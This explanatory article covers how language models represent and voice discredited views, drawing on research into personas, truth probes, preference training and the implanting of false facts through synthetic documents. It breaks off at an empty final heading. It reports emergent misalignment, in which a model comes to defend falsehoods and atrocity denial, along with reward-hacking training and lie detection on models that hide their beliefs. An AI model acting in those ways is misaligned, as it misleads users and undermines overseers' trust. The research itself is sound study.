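# Whether language models can voice minority and discredited views, and what this means for steering them

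## How one model comes to carry many viewpoints

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a huge amount of text until it can predict quite accurately how a piece of writing continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The people who wrote the training text disagree about religion, economics and diet, and a few of them believe the Earth is flat. A model trained on their writing can often produce a passable argument for their various positions. But when a prompt names no perspective, a chatbot tends to give a single answer in an even tone. The position the model takes in that case is its default view.

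Users sometimes need a model to argue for views other than its default. A historian may want an old controversy described as the losing side saw it, and a scientist may want the strongest case against a theory that everyone in the field accepts. The range of views a model can argue also bears on its steerability, which is how faithfully it takes up a specified perspective when its instructions or context call for it. A model with more perspectives to draw on might be easier to steer, but this depends partly on how it acquires those perspectives and on what later training does to them.

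### Predicting people who disagree

In pretraining, a language model takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. To generate text with the finished model, software draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

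Good prediction takes more than grammar. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives the example of a mystery novel that breaks off just before the detective names the murderer: to predict the next word, a model has to work out who did it. Opinions pose a similar problem. The next sentence of a political pamphlet depends heavily on who wrote the pamphlet, and the text seldom comes with a label. If it could have come from any of several kinds of author, the best prediction is a weighted sum over them:

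P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(author | text so far) × P(next word | author, text so far)

The first factor is a guess about who is writing, and the second is a forecast of what that person would write next. A model that treated all authors alike would predict most documents less accurately, because few documents express the average opinion. Training therefore rewards a model for telling authors apart and predicting how each would continue, whether or not the author is right.

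*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) studies this process using an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even when the statements contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each with ten statements by a single unidentified author, and trained a small network to predict them.

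Suppose the A and B sets are the same size and share no statements. If an article opens with an A statement, its author can't be B-type and is twice as likely to be A-type as O-type, because an O-type author draws from the A set only half the time. After five A statements in a row, the odds of an A-type author over an O-type one are 32 to 1.

The network learned to make this kind of inference. When Andreas let it write its own articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author. A simple classifier that read the network's internal numbers at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. Andreas could also control the network by starting it from the average internal state for A-type articles, which made it produce A-type statements 89% of the time.

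Neither the encyclopedia as a whole nor the network has a coherent view of anything. Andreas argues that there is no reason to expect a model trained on incompatible authors to hold, as a whole, a belief about any given statement, since the beliefs belong to the authors it models. (Whether large models still have some internal mark of truth is a separate question, which researchers study with classifiers called truth probes.) When nothing steered it toward one type of author, the network produced each type about as often as it appeared in the data. The output of a purely predictive model depends more on how common a view is in the text than on whether it is true.

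Product reviews are closer to internet text than lists of logical statements are, because reviewers contradict one another about the same goods. Andreas cites a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether a review was favourable, predicting this with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

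In principle, models treat rare and false opinions the same way. Andreas imagines a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes this, but a model can continue the text plausibly only by inferring what else such a person would probably believe.

### From base model to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, which is trained only to predict text and is awkward to converse with. As Understanding AI points out, a base model given the question "What's the capital of France?" may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because such questions often appear in lists. The usual remedy is to change the prompt, the text a model receives before it starts writing. If the prompt presents the same question as part of a dialogue between a user and an assistant, the base model will write the assistant's reply.

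After the prediction stage, developers usually train the model further, in what is called post-training. One kind is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers give the model example conversations and train it to predict the good answers in them. Another is preference training, which uses comparisons between answers. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people rank several answers, a second model learns from these rankings to score answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the model directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, without a second model. RLHF and DPO both normally include a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. OpenAI made InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, using supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF, with 40 contractors ranking the answers.

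Some of the evidence comes from a model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes as it processes text. The model represents each token as a long list of these numbers, which each layer updates in turn. We can picture this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that certain directions in this space correspond to concepts, and that the point's position along a direction reflects how salient the concept is at that moment. These concepts can be as concrete as basketball or as broad as a character trait.

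### One character among many

A persona is a character or type of person whose voice and opinions a model takes on. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, proposed describing chatbots this way. The prompt sets a scene, and the model continues with what the character in that scene would plausibly say. They add that the model is more like an improviser than an actor who has studied a part, because it simulates a range of possible characters and narrows that range as the conversation goes on.

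Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then asks it yes-or-no questions. The chatbot doesn't choose an object at the start. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and when the player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. On their account, a model's opinions are like the object in the game, produced to fit the conversation rather than settled beforehand. A user who coaxes a chatbot into defending a flat Earth has not uncovered its secret conviction, because the underlying model has no authentic voice and everything it says is role-play.

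Their paper was mainly about base models, and commercial assistants are much steadier. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay published by the AI company Anthropic, offers an explanation. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly meet. A strict version of this idea treats each post-training example as evidence about who is speaking, so it raises the weight of characters who would have given that answer and lowers the weight of the others. In terms of the sum above, post-training would change the probability of each author but not what that author would say. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong.

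Studies of models' internal activity fit the looser version. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extracted directions for many character types from several models and found one that tracks how far a model is acting as its usual assistant. The same direction exists in the base models, where Marks and colleagues say it seems to represent helpful, professional people. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took directions for character traits from early in pretraining and found that they could still push the fully post-trained model towards those traits. Post-training therefore seems to preserve much of the structure formed in pretraining. However, these results concern traits and character types, and opinions on contested questions might not follow the same pattern.

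The main objection is that post-training does more than choose a character. Some of the evidence comes from Marks and colleagues themselves. They wrote a message in the user's voice saying that a coin flip would decide the assistant's next task, with heads for a harmless probability exercise and tails for planning to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed it with heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Over many variants of the test, its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%. A character can't influence how someone else's coin lands, so post-training had evidently changed what the model writes outside the assistant's own lines.

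*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) makes a related argument that models which reason at length before answering need machinery for generating several answers, comparing them and deciding when to stop, and that little of this machinery involves personas. Marks and colleagues accept that heavier post-training could make their account less complete, though they had not noticed it predicting worse during 2025. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) recasts the dispute as a measurable question of how much of a finished model's behaviour one can understand by interrogating its base model. If post-training also alters how a model writes other people, its flat-Earther may be only the assistant's imitation of one.

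### Minority, heterodox and discredited views

Views can lie outside a model's default for different reasons. A minority view is one that few people in some population hold. A heterodox view departs from what most people, or most experts in a field, accept. A discredited view is one that people have examined and rejected on the evidence. A view can be all three at once, and its status can change over time.

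Continental drift was a heterodox view in 1920. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, had been arguing since 1912 that the continents move, while most geologists thought they stayed in place. Critics objected during the 1920s that the forces Wegener proposed were far too weak. In the 1960s, evidence from the ocean floor convinced the profession. This case doesn't quite fit the definitions, since a geologist in 1930 could have called drift discredited in good faith. Calling a view discredited reports a judgment made at a particular time, which later evidence can overturn.

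The luminiferous aether, by contrast, went from accepted to discredited. In 1880 nearly all physicists believed that light waves travel through this invisible medium, and doubting it was heterodox. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the Earth's motion through the aether in 1887 and failed to find it, and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 did not require an aether. A large collection of text may well include both Victorian books that treat the aether as fact and modern ones that explain why physicists gave it up, and a good predictor has to continue both. Shanahan and colleagues describe a small modern parallel in which a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may name France as champions, as a well-informed person would have done in 2018.

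The belief that the Earth is flat is now discredited beyond reasonable doubt. It is also heterodox and held by a minority, but those facts follow from its history and do not make it wrong.

Evidence can settle only part of the dispute between collectivism and individualism. It can settle whether a certain policy raises incomes, but not how much loyalty to a group should weigh against personal freedom. Collectivism may be a minority view in one country and the common view in another, without being discredited in either. A developer has an obvious reason to train a model not to assert that the Earth is flat, but no comparable reason to train it away from one side of a dispute about values. Speaking well for collectivism on request may therefore be an easier test for a model than speaking well for a flat Earth.

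### The argument in five claims

The case for expecting a model with many viewpoints to be easier to steer runs as follows:

1. Pretraining gives a model a wide repertoire of views.
2. Fine-tuning selects among these views without erasing the rest.
3. Prompts can bring the rest out.
4. A model that can voice rejected views can also criticise accepted ones.
5. A wider repertoire makes a model easier to steer.

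The encyclopedia and the product reviews support the claim that a model has a wide repertoire, but a model can recognize whose view a text expresses without being able to voice that view well. A writer at Understanding AI gave 143 words of a colleague's recent article to the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model identified the author correctly, although it had never seen the article, but it did a poor job of continuing the article in the colleague's style.

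If fine-tuning only selects among views, and prompts can undo the selection, then the views a model leaves unspoken are latent capacities, which it doesn't use by default but can use under a suitable prompt or after brief training. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* is more pessimistic. It describes a model as a market of competing predictors, in which post-training bankrupts every predictor that does not match the assistant, so that the model can no longer write other kinds of text. Marks and colleagues report an observation that counts against the extreme form of this view. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it treated them as a fragment of a programmer's notebook file and filled in the rest of the file, much as a base model might. The ability to write some other kinds of text therefore survives post-training,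 but this example does not show that the ability to voice other opinions does.

Criticising an accepted view demands more of a model than voicing a discredited one. A speech for a flat Earth can borrow from people who have already given such speeches, but a good attack on the aether in 1880 would have meant finding a weakness that few physicists had written about. A model might therefore manage the speech by imitation and have nothing useful to say about the aether. Another model might reason well enough to criticise the aether but refuse to give the speech because of its training.

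A wide range of viewpoints could make a model both easier and harder to steer. Users can call up a perspective they want, but the model can also drift into one that nobody chose. Shanahan and colleagues observe that users can coax a chatbot, deliberately or unwittingly, into a role quite different from the one its designers intended. A model with fewer viewpoints might stay in its assigned role more reliably.

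## Saying a view and representing it as true

A model that argues fluently for a discredited view may only be producing what a believer would say. It shows more commitment if it stands by the view when a user objects and reasons from it when answering other questions. Whether its internal activity represents the view as true, as it does the claim that Paris is in France, is a separate question. A chatbot playing Charles Darwin might say that light travels through the aether, withdraw the claim as soon as someone doubts it, and represent it as false throughout. Another chatbot might defend the same claim through a long argument because training made it resist correction, and still represent the claim as false.

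The distinction matters to anyone who wants a model to voice views it doesn't usually express. If voicing a view doesn't change what the model represents as true, a historian can have it argue for the aether without affecting its other work. Otherwise, the model may also assume the aether exists in tasks where nobody asked it to.

### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to tell whether the model represents a statement as true or false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built theirs from short, uncontroversial statements about cities, numbers and the meanings of Spanish words. They ran each statement through Llama 2 models and recorded the internal activity at the closing full stop, where the models seem to gather information about the whole sentence. In the larger models, the activity for true and false statements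 formed separate clusters.

The simplest probe takes the average position of each cluster and draws an arrow from false to true:

direction = average(true) − average(false)

score(statement) = direction · activity(statement)

The dot stands for a product that measures how far the statement's activity lies along the arrow. Many researchers instead use logistic regression to find the direction that best separates the two groups.

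Such a probe might only detect probable text, since true sentences are often likely. Marks and Tegmark tested this with negations. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable next country is France, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on statements like these. By contrast, a probe trained only on comparisons of numbers sorted true Spanish translations from false ones with over 95% accuracy. The direction also affected what the models wrote. When Marks and Tegmark added a direction learned from city statements to the 13-billion-parameter model's activity for a false translation, its verdict moved about 85% of the way to its usual verdict on a true one.

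*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why training on text prediction produces a truth direction, and it fits Andreas's encyclopedia. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model predicts text better if it tracks which kind it is reading. The paper reproduces the effect in a one-layer network, which first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false. If this explanation is right, the truth direction partly encodes what sort of author is writing, and we should expect role-play to disturb it.

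Raw scores have no natural zero and vary between models. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, therefore calibrated theirs:

calibrated score = (score − average for false) / (average for true − average for false)

Suppose known falsehoods average −2 and known truths average 3. A claim that scores −1 then has a calibrated score of 0.2, because it is a fifth of the way from the false average to the true one. The lift is the change in a claim's calibrated score after some treatment of the model.

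### What else the score might reflect

Marks and Tegmark used only statements that nobody disputes, so they could not separate truth from common belief. This is a serious limit for heterodox views. If someone in 1930 had built a probe on a model trained on that period's texts, the probe might have scored continental drift as false merely because most geologists rejected it. The dispute between collectivism and individualism is harder still, because there is no agreed set of true answers to train a probe on.

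A high score may also mean that a claim is true within a story. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth, including facts about fictional worlds, such as Frodo carrying the Ring to Mordor. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the same probes were little better than chance at detecting when a model changed its answer to please the user.

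A statement's position along the truth direction also depends on its coherence with the surrounding text. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that context could noticeably shift this position even when it had no bearing on whether the statement was true.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of probes on role-play in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They suspected that some probes track obedience, so they gave a model sums with a formatting rule that the correct answer broke and a wrong answer followed. For example, the correct answer was in round brackets when the prompt demanded square ones. They then measured how often a probe ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A probe trained in Marks and Tegmark's way scored 0.07, so it almost always ranked the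 wrong answer that followed the rule above the correct one that broke it. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested several detectors on models trained to hide verified beliefs and concluded that none could support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Probe results therefore deserve more weight when the model's behaviour agrees with them.

### Fifteen characters from the past

Sturgeon and colleagues measured both. They used ten historical figures, among them Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides and Richard Nixon, and five period types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character they generated 120 claims that are false today but that the character would have believed. One of Darwin's is that the aether transmits light. They compared these with 120 equally false claims on matched topics that the character would have rejected. For Darwin, these include misconceptions already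 debunked by his death in 1882. The two sets differ only in whether the character would have agreed with them.

They induced the characters in four ways, including a system prompt, example questions and answers, and persona fine-tuning. The system prompt, a standing instruction, described the character's identity, period, knowledge and way of speaking. The examples, placed before the conversation, were up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life that didn't name the person. For persona fine-tuning, they trained the model on 300 answers in the character's voice.

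Character training was a deeper intervention that began with a short constitution describing the character's voice and worldview. Another model wrote answers that followed the constitution, and DPO trained the target model to prefer them to its own out-of-character answers. The target model then trained on introspective self-descriptions in the character's voice.

Most of these worked as performances. Llama 3.3 70B answered every question about its identity in character under a system prompt, and 98.4% of them after persona fine-tuning. With the unnamed biographical facts, it answered in character only 50.4% of the time, and far more often for famous characters than for obscure ones.

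For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly across many subjects. In their main version, they trained Llama on bad medical advice, and it then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 6% of the time, up from zero.

To test commitment, they inserted a false claim into a conversation as the model's own earlier statement and had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The defence rate is the share of cases in which the model stood by the claim. The generalisation rate comes from a different follow-up, a question whose answer depends on the claim, and counts how often the model reasoned as if the claim were true. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

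| Training | Probe shift | Defence rate | Generalisation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The probe shifts are not strictly comparable. The persona fine-tuning figure is the rise in probe score for claims the character believed. The character training figure is the rise for claims the character believed minus the rise for matched claims it rejected, measured at layer 30. At layer 56 the same difference is +0.201, which is probably the better figure because the original probe fell to chance on chat-formatted text around layer 30 and recovered in deeper layers. The +0.28 for emergent misalignment covers only claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people behind them, while its 56% and 82% cover all 13 categories tested.

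Even so, persona fine-tuning is different. When a claim was true and the character would have accepted it, the fine-tuned models defended it 64.9% of the time. They defended the character's false beliefs 14.2% of the time, and often took a false claim back while still talking like Darwin.

### Why a character's beliefs score higher but not as true

Inducing a character such as Darwin lowered the raw probe scores of every kind of statement, but it lowered those of the character's own false beliefs least. At layer 30, a system prompt reduced the average score of false claims the character believed by 0.91 points and that of matched false claims it rejected by 1.88. Simple facts that hold in any era fell by 2.38, so the general drop can hardly mean disbelief. Chat formatting is known to shift all these scores together, so Sturgeon and colleagues rely on differences between categories. At layer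 56, the difference between the two kinds of false claim was 0.86 under a system prompt and 0.93 after persona fine-tuning, and it favoured the character's beliefs for all 15 characters.

Plausibility alone does not explain the difference, because the two kinds of claim scored almost the same before any character was induced. Extra context explains part of it. When Sturgeon and colleagues replaced the 32 biographical facts with neutral encyclopedia facts, Llama still showed a gap of about 0.33. Facts about other historical people gave 0.67, and facts about the right person 0.88. It seems that a general historical setting makes old beliefs fit better, and the particular character adds a little more. (On the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right person produced a gap.)

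A claim can fit the setting better while the model is still far from representing it as true. After persona fine-tuning, the claims a character believed had a calibrated score of 0.43 on Llama, below the midpoint between false and true, while truths the character would also have accepted scored 0.86. Fine-tuning had raised the 0.43 by only 0.05. The most likely reason is that the model already contains Darwin as a role and can play him without giving up what it learned from modern texts. A model trained only on old texts would not have that modern knowledge.

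Two further results support this reading. If the model had taken on a character's whole outlook, it should also have represented modern truths that the character rejected as less true. Under prompting and persona fine-tuning, it did not do so to any significant degree. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish what a character would endorse from what it would reject. The probe was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. The model can evidently represent what Darwin would say separately from what is true.

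### Where training reaches further

After character training, false claims that the characters believed scored higher on a truth probe for Llama, and modern truths they would have rejected scored lower. The trained models also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. This looks like the beginning of a changed worldview, though the probe evidence is less clear than the behaviour. Character training rotated the truth direction, so Sturgeon and colleagues had to retrain the probe for each character. With the original model's probe, the gap was only 0.04, compared with 0.201 with the retrained probes, and the drop for modern truths did not replicate. However, when they removed the direction that separates a character's beliefs from other falsehoods, 61% of the gap remained, which suggests that the retrained probe was not merely detecting old-fashioned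 topics.

Emergent misalignment is the clearest case of a change in what a model represents as true. After Llama was trained on medical data, its probe scores rose by 0.29 for claims denying atrocities and by 0.16 for conspiracy theories, a category that includes the flat Earth. Scores for ordinary facts barely changed. Narrow training data can also shift a model's stated opinions on other subjects, but here the internal representation shifted too. This result does not depend on retraining the probe, since the original model's probe showed a larger rise for atrocity denial, 0.48.

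The amount of training does not explain the contrast with role-play. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a model to play Ada Lovelace, using the same recipe and number of examples as for the misaligned medical-advice model. The Lovelace model defended her false beliefs 3.3% of the time, while the medical-advice model defended its falsehoods 45.8% of the time.

The misaligned models defended false claims at high rates in every category, even plain errors of geography, so much of the 56% behavioural figure for emergent misalignment reflects a general unwillingness to back down from falsehoods. The lift of 0.28 is also little more than a quarter of the distance from false to true, so the harmful claims moved towards true but may not have reached it.

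### Facts implanted through documents

All these methods change a model's view of the world indirectly, through a character or bad advice. Synthetic document fine-tuning targets a chosen fact directly. Researchers have a language model write thousands of articles, textbook passages and reports that take a false claim for granted, then train another model to predict them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used 40,000 such documents for each fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, and implanted 24 facts one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B.

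One implanted fact was the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. To test whether it affected other tasks, the researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also had a second model argue against the claim over several turns. Most of the implanted facts affected the model's work on such tasks, and the model still affirmed them after the debate. Telling the model that its training had included something false, and that it should reason from first principles, made it only slightly less likely to affirm them. A standard truth probe usually classed the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false.

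The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. Slocum and colleagues trained one model to accept that gravity follows an inverse-cube law instead of an inverse-square law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when they asked it to find errors in a passage stating the law, it could point out that the law was wrong.

A false report about a recent political event may conflict with very little in the training text, or with nothing if the event happened later. An inverse-cube law of gravity conflicts with centuries of physics. Planets could not keep stable orbits under it, so a model could detect the error from what it has learned about the solar system. This is probably why such false claims stay fragile after training. The new documents teach the claim without removing the many other things the model has learned that count against it. Training a model to believe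 in a flat Earth would meet the same difficulty, but training a model of 1920s texts to believe Wegener's theory of continental drift might have been easier.

A stricter probe found differences between truths and implanted falsehoods, even falsehoods that behaved like real knowledge. Slocum and colleagues searched a smaller model for any single direction that could separate the two. The probe caught most of the falsehoods and missed only the most plausible, all of which concerned recent events. The model may still have believed the falsehoods that the probe caught, because the synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up on that.

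An implanted belief also doesn't always guide later learning. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found that documents presenting cheating on coding tests as acceptable changed what a model said about cheating, even when it was challenged. But the documents did not stop later training on such cheating from making the model broadly misaligned.

### Whether a prompt alone can move the truth direction

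The evidence about prompts conflicts. Sturgeon and colleagues found little change in the truth representation, but Slocum and colleagues found that a false system prompt reversed the standard probe's result for most facts, much as document training did. The prompts differed in that Sturgeon and colleagues described a character without arguing for the aether, while Slocum and colleagues had a model write 20 maximally convincing prompts for each fact and kept the one that worked best. The beliefs produced by Slocum and colleagues' prompts tended to collapse when challenged.

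Long conversations can have a similar effect. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed a dialogue in which a chatbot comes to promote the spiritual power of chakras. By the end, Google's Gemma 3 27B represented false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, although its representation of general science stayed much the same. In a scripted argument between two chatbots about whether they were conscious, the representation flipped with each change of speaker. Science fiction stories in the prompt had much less effect than conversations in which the model had played a part. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign of role-play.

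Some of the reversals may also come from the probes. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe partly on cases where the prompt ordered the model to answer falsely, so that the obedient answer and the true answer differed. They tested it on personas including a flat-Earther and a Ptolemaic astronomer, placing both the true answer and the persona's answer after the same persona prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, it ranked true answers above false ones with a score of 0.976, compared with 0.607 for a probe trained in the older way. So the model still contains information about what the assistant would normally call true while it plays a flat-Earther. The study covered only single exchanges, so it is still unknown whether this holds in the long conversations.

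In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used a different tool, which translates a model's intermediate activity into words. When they put a false fact in the prompt of an ordinary Qwen 3 8B, the translations included words such as "false" and "wrong". They then trained the model to accept whatever the prompt stated, using documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by the fact. The words largely disappeared, even for facts that were not in the training data. When challenged, however, the model still abandoned the false fact more readily than models trained directly on a single fact.

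On balance, system prompts, biographical facts and brief fine-tuning on a character's speech change what a model says, and any internal change seems tied to the conversation or the role. Character training starts to change what the model treats as true, at least in the larger model, and emergent misalignment does so more clearly. Training on documents can make the model treat a chosen fact as true, if the fact does not contradict too much of what the model has already learned.

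## How fine-tuning suppresses a view without erasing it

Training on false documents gives a model a new belief, whereas ordinary post-training more often discourages views the model can already express. For example, people who compare two answers about the shape of the Earth prefer the accepted one, and training on their preferences makes the other answer rarer. The model may then have lost the ability to argue for a flat Earth, or it may only use that ability less often. An idealised account of preference training predicts that the ability survives and gives a formula for how often the model will use it.

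### What preference training aims for

RLHF trains a model to earn high scores from a reward model. If nothing else counted, the best possible model would always give the single highest-scoring answer to a prompt. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

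objective = average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model, base model)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the base model's. It is the average of log(new probability / base probability) over the answers the new model gives, and it is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. The larger β (beta) is, the more the reward counts relative to the KL term, and the further the model can move from its starting point.

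Once training has found the best balance, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective. This is only possible if reward − (1/β) × log(new probability / base probability) has the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives the formula:

new probability(answer | prompt) ∝ base probability(answer | prompt) × exp(β × reward(prompt, answer))

The base probability is how often the starting model gives that answer to that prompt. The reward is the answer's score, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so we divide each product by the total of all the products to make the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues divide the reward by the strength of the penalty, so β here is one over that strength. DPO aims for the same optimum.

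Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. This resembles the strict version of the persona account, in which each training example is evidence about who is speaking. In both accounts, training changes the weight of texts the model could already produce and adds no new ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer in 1930 had a language model. When asked whether the continents move, the base model says yes, the heterodox answer, 20% of the time and no, the accepted answer, 80% of the time. The raters are geologists of the period, and their ratings give the accepted answer a reward of 1 and the heterodox answer a reward of 0. Only the difference between the two rewards matters.

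With β at 1, the heterodox answer's weight stays at 0.2, while the accepted answer's weight rises to 0.8 × 2.718, or about 2.17. The heterodox share is 0.2 / 2.37, or 8.4%. With β at 5, the accepted answer's weight is 0.8 × 148.4, or about 119, and the heterodox share falls to 0.17%, roughly one answer in 600. The share never reaches zero at any finite β, because the formula only multiplies the 0.2 by a positive number.

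Now suppose the prompt asks for the case for moving continents as Wegener would have put it, and the base model gives the heterodox answer 99% of the time. If the raters still prefer the accepted answer by one unit, then at β = 5 the heterodox answer has a weight of 0.99 and the accepted answer has a weight of 0.01 × 148.4, so the heterodox share is about 40%. If the raters are content with an answer that does what the prompt asks, and so don't prefer the accepted one, the share stays at 99%.

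| Prompt | Base share of heterodox answer | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, accepted answer earns 1 more | 20% | 8.4% | 0.17% |
| Request for the heterodox view, same reward gap | 99% | 97% | 40% |
| Request for the heterodox view, no gap | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The same training can therefore make a view almost disappear from a model's default answers yet leave it easy to obtain on request. How easy depends on what the raters reward when a prompt asks for the view. Raters who value following instructions might even score Wegener's case above an explanation of why he was wrong, and training would then push its share of the answers above 99%.

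The one-unit gap is only an assumption, but *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) shows how to measure real gaps. It has reward models score every possible answer to a survey question, then turns the scores into shares with the same exponential function.

When two answers earn equal rewards, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leaves the ratio between them as it was in the base model, whatever the penalty's weight β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) prove this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. If raters score essays defending collectivism and essays defending individualism equally, the side that was rarer in the base model stays just as rare relative to the other.

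### How small a share can get

A share that never reaches zero may still be too small to matter. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives some probability to every answer the starting model could give, and concludes that the model can't collapse onto a few answers. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this probability can be negligible. They describe a penalty strength of 0.001 as common, which corresponds to a β of 1,000. A reward gap of only 0.1 then multiplies the odds in favour of the preferred answer by more than 10^43, so no user would ever see the other answer. Even a prompt that raised the other answer's share in the starting model to 99% would not help if the same reward gap applied. With a β this large, the model will voice a penalised view on request only if the raters stop penalising it when someone asks for it.

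Real training may stop well short of this optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping early. The starting point also differs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty usually ties the model to the version that has already been through supervised fine-tuning. If that stage had cut the heterodox share from 20% to 2%, preference training at β = 1 would reduce it to about 0.7%.

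A bigger idealisation is that the formula lets training change the probabilities for one prompt without affecting any other. Real networks compute all their answers with the same weights, so training a model to deny continental drift in reply to plain questions also changes weights it uses when somebody asks it to speak as Wegener, even if no rater saw such a request. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) found that one-sided training can also lower steerability. The formula can't show how much of a suppressed view survives in a real network, so researchers have to look inside one.

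### Wrappers around old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues provided early controlled evidence in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023). They used small networks and artificial tasks, so they knew exactly which abilities each network had before fine-tuning. In one experiment, a network first learned to count the occurrences of a chosen letter (a, b or c) in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count only b's, using strings with exactly one more b than a. The network could get these right by counting the a's, as it had before, and adding one.

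The network's accuracy at counting a's soon collapsed. But Jain and colleagues could restore much of the old ability by deleting 5 to 15 neurons when the network had seldom practised counting b's and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) was low. Performance on the new task fell as the old one recovered. They could also still recover the number of a's from the network's internal activity using a simple classifier. They call the few neurons responsible a wrapper, meaning a small, local change on top of an ability that otherwise still works.

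They also retrained the fine-tuned networks on the original task. In favourable cases the networks counted a's well again within 100 to 1,000 steps, and in the least favourable case within about 3,000. A comparison network that had only ever learned to count b's took about 4,500 steps, and couldn't learn to count a's well without a higher learning rate.

A second test used networks that write short children's stories. Jain and colleagues trained them to include features such as a plot twist when asked, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. The most effective method cut twists to 12% of stories, the same share as in a network that had never seen twists in pretraining. When both networks then trained on stories with twists, the one that had previously learned to write them reached 56% after 30 steps, while the other reached 31% and had caught up by 3,000 steps. So the first network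 still had most of what it needed to write a twist when the retraining began.

This result has two limits when applied to opinions. Recovering the old abilities required editing the model's internals or training it further, which an ordinary chatbot user can't do. Higher learning rates also changed those abilities more deeply, so the wrapper description fits light fine-tuning better than heavy fine-tuning.

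### Quick suppression and slow loss

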